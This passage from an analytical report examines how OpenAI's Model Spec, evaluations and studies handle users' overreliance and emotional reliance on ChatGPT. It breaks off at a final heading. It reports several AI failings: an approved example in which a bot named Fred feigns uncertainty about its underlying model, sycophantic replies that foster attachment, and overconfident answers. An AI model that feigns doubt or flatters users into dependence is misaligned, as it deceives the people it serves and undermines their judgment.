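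OpenAI has been less consistent about when people should consult the model. Its help page recommends using ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source", while Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, has recommended it as a "second opinion", according to The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*. People seeking a second opinion already have a view to compare with the model's answer, whereas those who start from its draft may never form one and have to find the mistakes in text that already looks finished.

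### Who is best placed to act, and does anyone enforce the rules?

OpenAI's main argument for relying on developers is that developers know their users and the setting. This is a good argument for specialized products. Unlike OpenAI, which supplies the model through an API, a hospital software company can find out which errors nurses miss, put the patient's record next to the summary, and block a prescription until someone has confirmed the dose.

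The argument doesn't work for ChatGPT, where OpenAI is the developer and controls the interface. It can test different warnings on real users and see whether they open the sources. OpenAI also encourages people to ask about their health, and offers a service called ChatGPT Health. Yet when it was sued over allegedly inaccurate medical advice, its spokesman said that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*. Both positions are defensible, but together they leave users to work out how much to rely on a product that OpenAI built for health questions.

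OpenAI does enforce its policies in general. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes using classifiers, reasoning models, human reviewers and user reports to find violations. *Safety checks*, an OpenAI page for developers, explains that the company grades requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

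These systems scan for dangerous content. They don't detect whether a developer has skipped human review, because a tax-advice tool sends much the same requests whether or not an accountant reads the answers. OpenAI could audit a sample of developers or ask them for records of their reviews, but it has published no figures on compliance with the review rules and no example of a developer it penalized for breaking them. Its help page on account warnings lists harassment, attempts to bypass safeguards and spam as examples of what can lead to a warning, but does not mention unreviewed advice.

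Even if OpenAI published its total enforcement figures, they would not show whether any lawyer or doctor had checked an answer. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, for example, reports in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but a total like that can include any kind of violation, from spam to weapons research.

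## What does the Model Spec tell the model to do about uncertainty?

Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, the model should express uncertainty whenever that would or should change what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm. This rule has the lowest authority level in the document, so context can override it. The rules against factual errors and sycophancy rank higher, and the rule on medical, legal and financial advice ranks higher still. All four rules govern what the model writes. OpenAI's published test of compliance with the Model Spec doesn't measure whether users notice the expressed uncertainty and check the answers.

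### How the rules developed

OpenAI (2024) published the first draft of the Model Spec on May 8, 2024, as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce training data. The draft contained broad objectives, rules that developers and users could not override, and defaults that they could. One default was "Express uncertainty." Under another, on being helpful without overstepping, the model was to provide information on legal, medical and financial topics but not regulated advice.

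OpenAI released a major revision of the Model Spec on February 12, 2025. In a note added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the announcement of the first draft, OpenAI said the revision reinforced its commitments to customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the revised document uses a chain of command, boundaries and default behaviors to handle conflicts between the company's goals.

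The table compares the first draft with the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Much of the October wording on uncertainty and errors probably dates from the February revision, because each of those sections has an example set in January 2025 and OpenAI mentions no specific change to these four rules in its summaries of the September and October updates.

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2025 | Authority level in October 2025 |
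|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Express doubt when a question is beyond the model's knowledge or reasoning | The same, with a test for when doubt matters | Guideline |
| Factual errors | No separate section, but a default on objectivity asks for accuracy | Avoid errors; if confidence is too low, use a tool, hedge or explain | User |
| Sycophancy | No separate section | Don't change facts or a stance just to agree with the user | User |
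| Regulated advice | Give information, not regulated advice; keep any disclaimer short | Give information, not definitive advice; include a short disclaimer | Developer |

One example in the first draft hinted at the later rule on sycophancy. A user asks which president the model prefers, and OpenAI marks "I like whichever president you like!" as a bad answer. By October 2025, OpenAI had moved a similar exchange to the new section on sycophancy, which says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than simply praise it.

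OpenAI also changed its recommended reply to a user who insists that the Earth is flat. In 2024, the recommended reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model wasn't there to persuade anyone. In 2025, it began by saying that the scientific consensus is that the Earth isn't flat. The earlier reply could have left the user thinking that the model had no strong view.

### What can override each rule

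Every instruction in the October 2025 Model Spec has an authority level. Nobody can override a root instruction in a conversation, and only OpenAI can override a system one. Developers can override a developer-level default, but users can't. Both developers and users can override a user-level default with an explicit instruction. Guidelines are the weakest, because contextual cues, background knowledge or a user's history can override them without an explicit instruction. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

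The rule on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, so the model could stop following it without being told to. If an accountant has asked for one-line answers all morning and then asks for the tax rate on a foreign dividend, the model might infer that she doesn't want qualifications, leave out an "I think" and give her a wrong rate with no warning. Personalization in ChatGPT could have the same effect. OpenAI promises that personalization will never override anything above the guideline level, which protects the rules on errors and sycophancy but not the rule on uncertainty.

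OpenAI has good reasons to allow some flexibility. It wants to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level so that its models aren't paternalistic, and the right way to express doubt depends on the setting. For example, a program that expects a number from the model may crash if it receives "about 40, I think".

Two user-level rules also limit the risk. The rule on errors says that a model that lacks confidence should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. The rule against lying says it should be forthright about its confidence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness should change only when someone openly asks, so that the change is visible. Together, these rules seem to let the model adapt how it words its doubts to the context, but not present a guess as a fact. OpenAI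 doesn't spell out this distinction, and a model may not learn it reliably in training.

An explicit instruction can lead the model to express false uncertainty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and told it to conceal this. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved answer is that it isn't sure. The user can't distinguish this from real uncertainty. OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies.

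The rule on regulated advice is harder for users to change. A patient can't remove the disclaimer by asking, but a company that makes a tool for doctors can. This division is sensible if the company knows that its users are doctors, though the model has to rely on the company's claim that they are.

### When the model should express doubt

The first draft gave little guidance on when doubt was worth mentioning. The October 2025 version tells the model to consider whether expressing doubt would or should influence the user's behavior. It also tells the model to weigh how uncertain it is and what could happen to the user "from relying on a wrong answer", which ranges from minor embarrassment to serious physical harm.

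Both versions of the Model Spec tell the model to be more cautious when the stakes are high. This improves on GPT-4's training rubric, which required the same cautious wording in all regulated advice.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings calculated from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model may have memorized it. OpenAI approves of stating it plainly and treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault, because the answer is still right. But the model is unlikely to have seen the hash of "gremlin" and can't guess it, so OpenAI wants it to say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe" breaks the rule, and giving one with no qualification is worse.

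OpenAI counts a wrong final answer to a hard math problem as a minor issue if the model identifies an assumption that it isn't sure about. One reason it is more forgiving here than with an incorrect hash hedged with "I believe" may be that the user can examine a doubtful assumption, but can't tell from "I believe" which of the hash's 32 characters might be wrong.

The 2025 version gives more examples of useful hedges. If asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the model may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not 127, because the precise figure would imply knowledge it lacks. If it writes a poem whose lines must have 9 or 13 syllables, it should suggest that the user double-check the count. For the population of Paraguay, it should search the web, since its stored figure is probably out of date and removing the doubt is better than expressing it.

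By default, OpenAI wants the model to express doubt in ordinary words, not percentages, though users and developers can ask for numbers. Words are easy to read but carry less information. "I think" could describe an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right or one with an 80 percent chance, and a user might want to check the first but not the second. Steyvers and colleagues found that even three levels of wording can help if they match the model's internal probability.

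None of the four rules uses the word "overreliance" or describes users who stop scrutinizing answers. OpenAI comes closer in a comment on regulated advice, where it notes that ChatGPT has a general disclaimer to check important facts and adds that users "should not rely solely on the model response". The comment was already in OpenAI's announcement of the first draft. OpenAI wrote it for readers of the document, not as an instruction to the model, so ChatGPT users won't necessarily see it.

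The Model Spec's clearest description of how users stop scrutinizing a model is in its section on AI agents that take actions such as booking travel. OpenAI warns there that asking users to confirm trivial steps could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", the same mechanism that leads people to ignore frequent alarms. The section is root-level, but the warning is part of its reasoning about how widely to define an agent's task and doesn't apply to ordinary answers.

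### The ranking of outcomes

The first draft of the Model Spec ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The October 2025 version includes the same ranking. OpenAI added that the ranking is not a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that the model should use reasoning and tools to become more certain where it can.

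The ranking gives only an order. To decide when to hedge, a model also needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is. The following values are invented for illustration and don't come from OpenAI: 1 for a confident right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −2 for a confident wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected values are:

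hedged answer = 0.8*p* − (1 − *p*) = 1.8*p* − 1

confident answer = *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

With these values, the model should decline to answer when *p* is below about 56 percent, because 1.8*p* − 1 is then negative and hedging is worse than silence. It should hedge between about 56 and 83 percent, and answer plainly above that, where 3*p* − 2 is greater than 1.8*p* − 1.

| Chance of being right | No answer | Hedged answer | Confident answer |
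|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −0.28 | −0.80 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Higher stakes raise both thresholds. If a hedged wrong answer about a drug dose scores −4 and a confident one scores −10, with the other values unchanged, the model should hedge only when the answer is more than 83 percent likely to be right, and answer plainly only above 97 percent. This is one way to make OpenAI's instruction about high stakes precise.

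Other values that fit the same ranking would lead a model never to hedge. For example, if a hedged right answer has a value of 0.1 and a hedged wrong answer has a value of −1.9, then either silence or a confident answer is always better than hedging. A company whose labelers strongly disliked hedged answers could therefore train such a model while following the ranking exactly.

The values also depend on how users respond to hedges. A hedged wrong answer is less harmful than a confident one mainly because the hedge may prompt someone to check. If everyone ignores hedges, both wrong answers have a value of −2, and hedging only makes the right answers a little less convenient. Overreliance therefore weakens the case for hedging, and OpenAI would need evidence about users to know by how much.

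A model also needs a good estimate of *p*. If it puts *p* at 90 percent when the true figure is 70 percent, it will answer plainly and get an expected value of 0.10 instead of the 0.26 from hedging. Moore's finding that recent models are overconfident, especially on hard tasks, suggests they would often make this mistake.

### Overreliance and OpenAI's three risks

The overview of the October 2025 Model Spec describes three broad categories of risk. The first is misaligned goals, where the model pursues the wrong objective, for instance by deleting all the files when asked to clean up a user's desktop. The second is execution errors, where the model understands the task but gets it wrong, for instance by giving an incorrect medication dosage. The third is harmful instructions, where the model would cause harm if it simply followed the request.

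Overreliance fits best under execution errors. OpenAI's suggested remedies for these include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. But unlike an execution error, overreliance depends on the user as well as the model. In the formula for accepted errors, avoiding mistakes lowers the model's error rate, while expressing uncertainty is supposed to lower the share of errors that users accept.

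Some of what OpenAI called overreliance in 2023 doesn't fit any of the three categories. For example, a student might hand in the model's proofs instead of learning to write them. The proofs are what the student asked for, they contain no mistakes, and the request was harmless.

The closest protection is a guideline on pointing out conflicts between a request and the user's broader goals, which the model should assume include learning and self-improvement. The model may briefly mention that copying a proof won't help the student learn, but must then respect the student's decision. By contrast, in October 2025 OpenAI gave root-level authority, its strongest level, to a new section on users' real-world ties, which addresses another kind of dependence.

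### The August 2026 update

OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026. Three of the changes summarized in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* bear on uncertainty. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, and removed outdated guidance for models that did not reason before answering. The summary doesn't give the new section's authority level or mention any change to the ranking or to the rule on expressing uncertainty.

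The title of the new section recalls the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI urged developers to document what their products could and couldn't do. Users are more likely to learn of a relevant limit at the right time if the model itself tells them. For example, before relying on the model's summary of a scanned contract, a user needs to know that it couldn't read page 7.

False premises matter because a model can reinforce a mistake it did not introduce. If someone asks why Einstein won a second Nobel Prize and the model offers a reason, the user will probably come away more certain that he did. Measures of overreliance that count only people whose initial beliefs were correct would miss this case. The October 2025 version already encouraged the model to correct factual mistakes gently, but only as part of a guideline.

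The removed guidance was probably about showing work. In the October 2025 version, a model without a hidden chain of thought (text some models generate while working through a problem) could answer a hard question with something like an inner monologue, trying one approach after another. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its current models learn during training to work through such problems and no longer need the advice.

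Hidden reasoning may produce more right answers, but it gives users less to inspect because OpenAI shows it to them only in summary, if at all. The 2025 Model Spec partly made up for this by asking the model to explain its answer after giving it. For example, if a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the model should estimate about 100 and then list its assumptions. OpenAI marks giving only the number as a violation. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations also increased agreement with wrong answers.

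### Testing whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text or have unintended effects. In March 2026, it released a test of how closely the models follow the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test's 596 prompts, which cover 225 "focus areas", each a specific clause of the Spec.

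Each prompt is a short conversation paired with a rubric that describes a compliant response. GPT-5 and other models helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking grades the tested model's response five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The median is the final score, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

| Model | Share of responses that complied |
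|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The 15-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Thinking is too large to be due to chance. Some of it reflects changes to the Model Spec since OpenAI trained the older model, but Guo and Wolfe argue that there was also real improvement. The gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 prompts and could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own responses, which may have helped it get the top score. Guo and Wolfe checked the rubrics against human judgments, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

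They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each situation is or how often it arises. Omitting a warning about a drug interaction could count the same as writing three haikus when the developer wanted one. The prompts are also simple, everyday, text-only requests that don't try to trick the model.

The test can't show whether a model hedges at the right times. It has fewer than three prompts per focus area on average, so it can detect a model that almost never admits doubt, but not one that admits it on only half of its doubtful answers. Researchers would need hundreds of questions with known answers to compare how often the model hedges when it is right and when it is wrong. OpenAI says it uses more targeted tests for truthfulness and sycophancy.

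No users take part in the test, so a response that tells someone to double-check the syllables in a poem can pass whether or not a reader would count them. An increase from 72 to 87 percent means that models follow OpenAI's instructions more often, and it may mean that users get better answers, but it doesn't measure how well people judge those answers.

### Fewer caveats

Under the Model Spec, the model should express doubt where it matters, but OpenAI has also promoted newer models as having fewer caveats. When it updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, it said the model gave more accurate answers and reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" that could interrupt a conversation. It presented these changes as a response to user feedback.

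This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rule on uncertainty, because a caveat need not mean that the model doubts its answer. It can be a warning about smoking, a reminder that the model is an AI or a suggestion to see a lawyer. Even a hedge may have a purpose other than expressing doubt. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should reply that some people believe in her and some don't, in case a child is listening. OpenAI calls this "hedging appropriately".

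The October 2025 version also contains a guideline against excessive hedging and disclaimers, with "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" as an example. Users lose nothing when that phrase is removed, since it would fit almost any answer, but they could lose important information if a caveat like "this figure may be out of date" is removed. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which kind of caveat became rarer. Overly declarative phrasing also became rarer, and if that means fewer sweeping statements, some answers could sound less certain.

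An invented example shows what OpenAI would have to measure. Both models in the table give 100 answers, 20 of them wrong.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hedge | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 5 | 8 |

The newer model's hedges are much more informative, since 60 percent of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with 25 percent for the older model. A user who checks every hedged answer has a third as many to check with the newer model but misses three more errors. That is probably a good trade for someone asking about films, but probably not for a pharmacist. If the older model hedged so often that its user stopped reading the hedges, the newer model might be safer for both of them.

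## How did emotional reliance become a separate safety category?

In August 2024, OpenAI described emotional reliance as a possible social effect of GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, and said the subject needed more study. By the end of October 2025, it had forbidden its models to encourage such reliance and had added a test for it to the standard checks on new models. OpenAI uses the term for unhealthy emotional dependence on, or attachment to, ChatGPT. Overreliance involves trusting a model's mistakes, as when a lawyer files a brief full of invented cases, and it doesn't require any emotional attachment. Emotional reliance can do harm even when the model's answers are all correct, for example if someone withdraws from their friends in favor of the chatbot. OpenAI had good reasons to treat emotional reliance as a hazard, but its tests measure what the model writes, not whether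 users become less dependent.

### What testers said to GPT-4o

GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person does. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a section on "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". Anthropomorphization means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. More than 100 outside red teamers tested the model between March and June 2024, and anthropomorphism was one of their topics. In the last phase, 65 of them talked to the model in the iPhone app, which is closer to ordinary use than the developer tool Labenz had used to test GPT-4.

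During early testing, OpenAI noticed red teamers and users inside the company using language that might mean they were forming a connection with the model. Its one example was "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks seemed harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. The example is weak evidence of attachment, since a tester whose access was about to end could have said it as a joke.

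OpenAI saw two risks in a humanlike voice. The first was that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for other people, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. The second was that users might believe more of the model's mistakes. Hallucinations can already lead to misplaced trust, and OpenAI warned that a humanlike voice might make that trust "increasingly miscalibrated". It added that a model that completes tasks and remembers details about the user creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". For example, a user may be less inclined to check train times given by an assistant that has just asked about her mother's operation.

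OpenAI cited other research for these concerns and did not test whether people are more likely to believe errors they hear than errors they read. The closest experiment in the card was a study of political persuasion with more than 3,800 survey participants. Conversations with the voice model shifted their opinions 65 percent as much as conversations with a human did. This result is mildly reassuring, but the experiment didn't compare voice with text or measure whether listeners accepted false statements.

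The passage appears in a chapter on societal impacts. OpenAI discussed other voice risks, such as identifying a stranger from a recording, in a separate chapter that described safeguards and reported test scores. For emotional reliance, it promised only further study.

### The studies with MIT

OpenAI's safety researchers joined a team at MIT to study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which the company had never done before, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. One researcher described the work to the newspaper as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find." The two teams surveyed users, analyzed their conversations and ran a randomized trial.

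In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied existing ChatGPT users. They had a language model search more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, without any person reading the text. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

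A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Most of the about 6,000 power users, who mostly spoke English, rarely or never showed most of the signs. The top tenth for each sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide the people OpenAI most needed to know about. Over the three-month study, most power users changed little, while small groups showed more or fewer signs than before.

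The survey probably missed some relevant people. Phang and colleagues offered it on ChatGPT's website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, and users chose whether to answer. The automated search could also misread conversations. It counted a long conversation even if only one message triggered it, though the researchers adjusted for this separately. When someone's conversations became more emotional, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something in the person's life was the cause.

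The randomized trial could address some questions of cause. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 109 people each, combining text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at being separated from it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

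The table shows how the voice groups' final scores differed from the text group's, in points on each scale, after adjusting for participants' earlier scores and time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Neutral voice vs. text | Engaging voice vs. text |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

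All six differences favor voice and are statistically significant but small. They don't fit the expectation that a humanlike voice would make people more attached. The advantages faded among people who used the chatbot more each day. In that group, people using the neutral voice had more problematic use and less contact with other people than those using text.

The adjustment for time also limits what the table can show. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text used it for 4.35. If a voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, an analysis that holds time constant will leave that effect out. The table therefore compares voice and text among people who use them for the same amount of time, and doesn't give the total effect of adding a voice to ChatGPT.

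The trial shows why it is risky to judge the effects of voice from people who chose to use it. In an early sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found most signs of emotion 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, which assigned participants to voice or text at random, Fang and colleagues found more emotional content in text. A plausible explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, and random assignment removes that difference.

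Participants who used the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier, had less contact with other people and were more dependent on it. In a regression of final scores on daily use, the coefficient was 0.10 for dependence, 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for contact with others. But participants decided for themselves how far to exceed five minutes a day. A breakup in the second week might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which wouldn't account for the breakup.

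The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the slight overall declines in loneliness and socializing. It first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any increase during that week.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it, with a coefficient of 0.13. This is consistent with OpenAI's warning about voice and trust, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have increased trust instead. They didn't test whether the more trusting participants accepted more wrong answers.

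Fang and colleagues also found that, among heavy users, time spent with ChatGPT was more strongly linked to dependence for people assigned non-personal topics than for those who could discuss anything. Someone who asks about budgets or history every day may therefore come to feel that they need ChatGPT without treating it as a companion.

### Emotional reliance becomes disallowed content

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it had made meaningful progress in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also named long conversations as an area where the company needed to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 and published the test results on October 27.

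OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of whether the model produces content that breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The test's not_unsafe score is the share of responses that do not break the relevant policy. The addendum listed emotional reliance in the same table as hate, harassment and sexual content. A reply could fail for encouraging an unhealthy attachment, even if it was accurate and the user had asked for it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the test would be part of its baseline safety testing for future models.

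| Test | August 15 model | October 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, not_unsafe | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health, not_unsafe | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The share of responses that failed the emotional reliance test fell from 49.3 to 2.4 percent. OpenAI created the test after releasing the August model, then ran it on that model retrospectively. The test used deliberately difficult conversations, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly, and OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

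Choosing cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two equally good models each handle 90 of 100 conversations well and fail on a different ten. If a company builds its test from the ten that the first model failed, the first model will score 0 percent and the second 100 percent. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, since the August model passed half the test, but it probably accounts for some of the gain.

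Two other estimates were lower. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut responses that fell short of its standard for emotional reliance by about 80 percent in real ChatGPT traffic. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate 507 responses to difficult conversations of this kind, and they found 42 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The three figures aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians' baseline was an older model. Their result is still the best evidence of a real improvement, since the other two rely on OpenAI's own measurements.

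OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the share of users was the same in February 2026, when the company reported more than 900 million weekly users, the group would have included at least 1.35 million people a week.

Small classification errors can greatly change the estimate because the behavior is rare. Suppose 500 people in a million are attached and a classifier finds all of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent, and two-thirds of them will be false positives. A classifier that misses many attached users could instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates might change materially. The figure also covers possible signs of attachment,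 so it may include people who are perfectly well.

The last two rows of the table give results on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The October model hallucinated on 52 percent of them, up from 49 percent before the update, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. OpenAI reported these results without discussing the decline. If users accepted the same share of wrong answers from both models, they would accept about 6 percent more errors on questions like these. The update therefore made the model much better on the emotional reliance test but slightly worse on a measure that matters for reliance on factual answers.

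### A rule that users can't switch off

On the same day, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec. The model may not engage users in any relationship that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI gave the section root authority, its strongest level, which mostly covers matters such as catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. A company selling a virtual girlfriend therefore can't simply instruct the model to discourage customers from seeing their friends.

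The rule doesn't forbid attachment. In one example, a user says they are developing romantic feelings for the model. The approved reply says this is okay if the feelings don't damage the user's relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters in life. The reply OpenAI rejects says the model feels a special connection too and sees the user "like they never could", where "they" means other people.

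Another example is closer to overreliance in the older sense. A user who is no longer sure about their boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. The approved reply is a question about what has changed, while the rejected one is "Honestly? Yes." followed by advice to move on. OpenAI wants the model to help people find their own way instead of making decisions for them. Even a user who felt no affection for the model would, by accepting the rejected advice, be letting it decide based on a single sentence.

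*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by OpenAI's head of model behavior and policy, explains part of the reasoning. According to the essay, training strongly influences how alive a model seems, so OpenAI can decide what to encourage. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be warm without appearing to have an inner life, because it thinks a fictional backstory or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence. ChatGPT may still answer "I'm doing well" when asked how it is, because constant reminders that it has no feelings would be tiresome.

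### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec on December 18, 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) links the update to growing pressure over safety as teenagers made chatbots part of their routine.

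The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said trusted adults should supervise and discuss young people's use of AI, to help them critically review what chatbots offer and develop independent thinking and skills. So his concern included not only attachment but also the errors and lost learning that OpenAI had discussed under overreliance in 2023.

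To apply the rules, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers. In December, it was starting to introduce a system that estimates users' ages, and said it would treat people as under 18 when their age was uncertain. This protects more teenagers but restricts some adults until they verify their age. ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). On the same day, it clarified the Model Spec's principles on how the model should relate to teenagers.

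### The test in 2026

The original test is particularly weak at detecting attachment, which tends to develop over many messages, because OpenAI's standard tests grade only the model's final response in a fixed conversation. A model could flatter a lonely user throughout a long conversation and still pass if its last message recommended calling a friend.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, describes a test in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so the conversation can develop in different directions. OpenAI, which had announced work on such methods in February, grades every reply. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well on emotional reliance as the model it replaced.

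The new score is the share of individual messages that comply, so it can make a model seem safer than it is over a whole conversation. If 95 percent of messages comply and failures occur independently, a conversation with 20 replies has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, chance of containing no violation. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share of conversations without a violation would be higher. Finding that share would require data on how many conversations contain at least one violation.

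Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. OpenAI found a significant decline in the model's performance on self-harm in the simulated conversations, but no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with live users. It said it would investigate the difference.

A similar conflict appeared in tests of GPT-Live-1, a new voice model. It can listen and speak at the same time, which makes it more like a human conversation partner. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 8, 2026) compares GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode. The table shows the emotional reliance scores.

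| Prompts | Older voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Older small model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

On emotional reliance prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 failed 18 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the older model. This was the only one of the six categories in which its score fell. OpenAI noted that the decline was not statistically significant. A difference of this size would normally be significant with about 270 prompts per model, so the test probably used fewer and could easily have missed a real decline.

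The new model's lower score is also worth taking seriously because OpenAI built this test around cases that the older voice models had handled badly, which should have given the new model an advantage.

The synthetic prompts gave the opposite result. OpenAI generated them from its safety policies, so they tend to present clear, intentional examples of each risk. Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model toward an unsafe reply. OpenAI said that strong results on synthetic prompts might not carry over to such conversations. Prompts from real users are more informative about emotional reliance, because a user may become attached through hundreds of ordinary exchanges.

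The GPT-Live card also shows red teamers' influence on OpenAI's work more clearly than the GPT-4 card did. OpenAI said it used their early findings to choose which areas to concentrate its safeguards on, including emotional reliance. It reported that later rounds of testing confirmed the safeguards were robust, though the score of 0.82 gives some reason to doubt this.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated the rule more broadly, saying that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. Users under 18 get further protections, including bans on romantic roleplay and on the model presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the emotional reliance test for teenagers. OpenAI now called its main measure the safe completion rate and warned that policies, graders and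 test cases change between cards. The 0.976 from October 2025 therefore can't serve as a baseline for later models.

### Arguments for the category and objections to it

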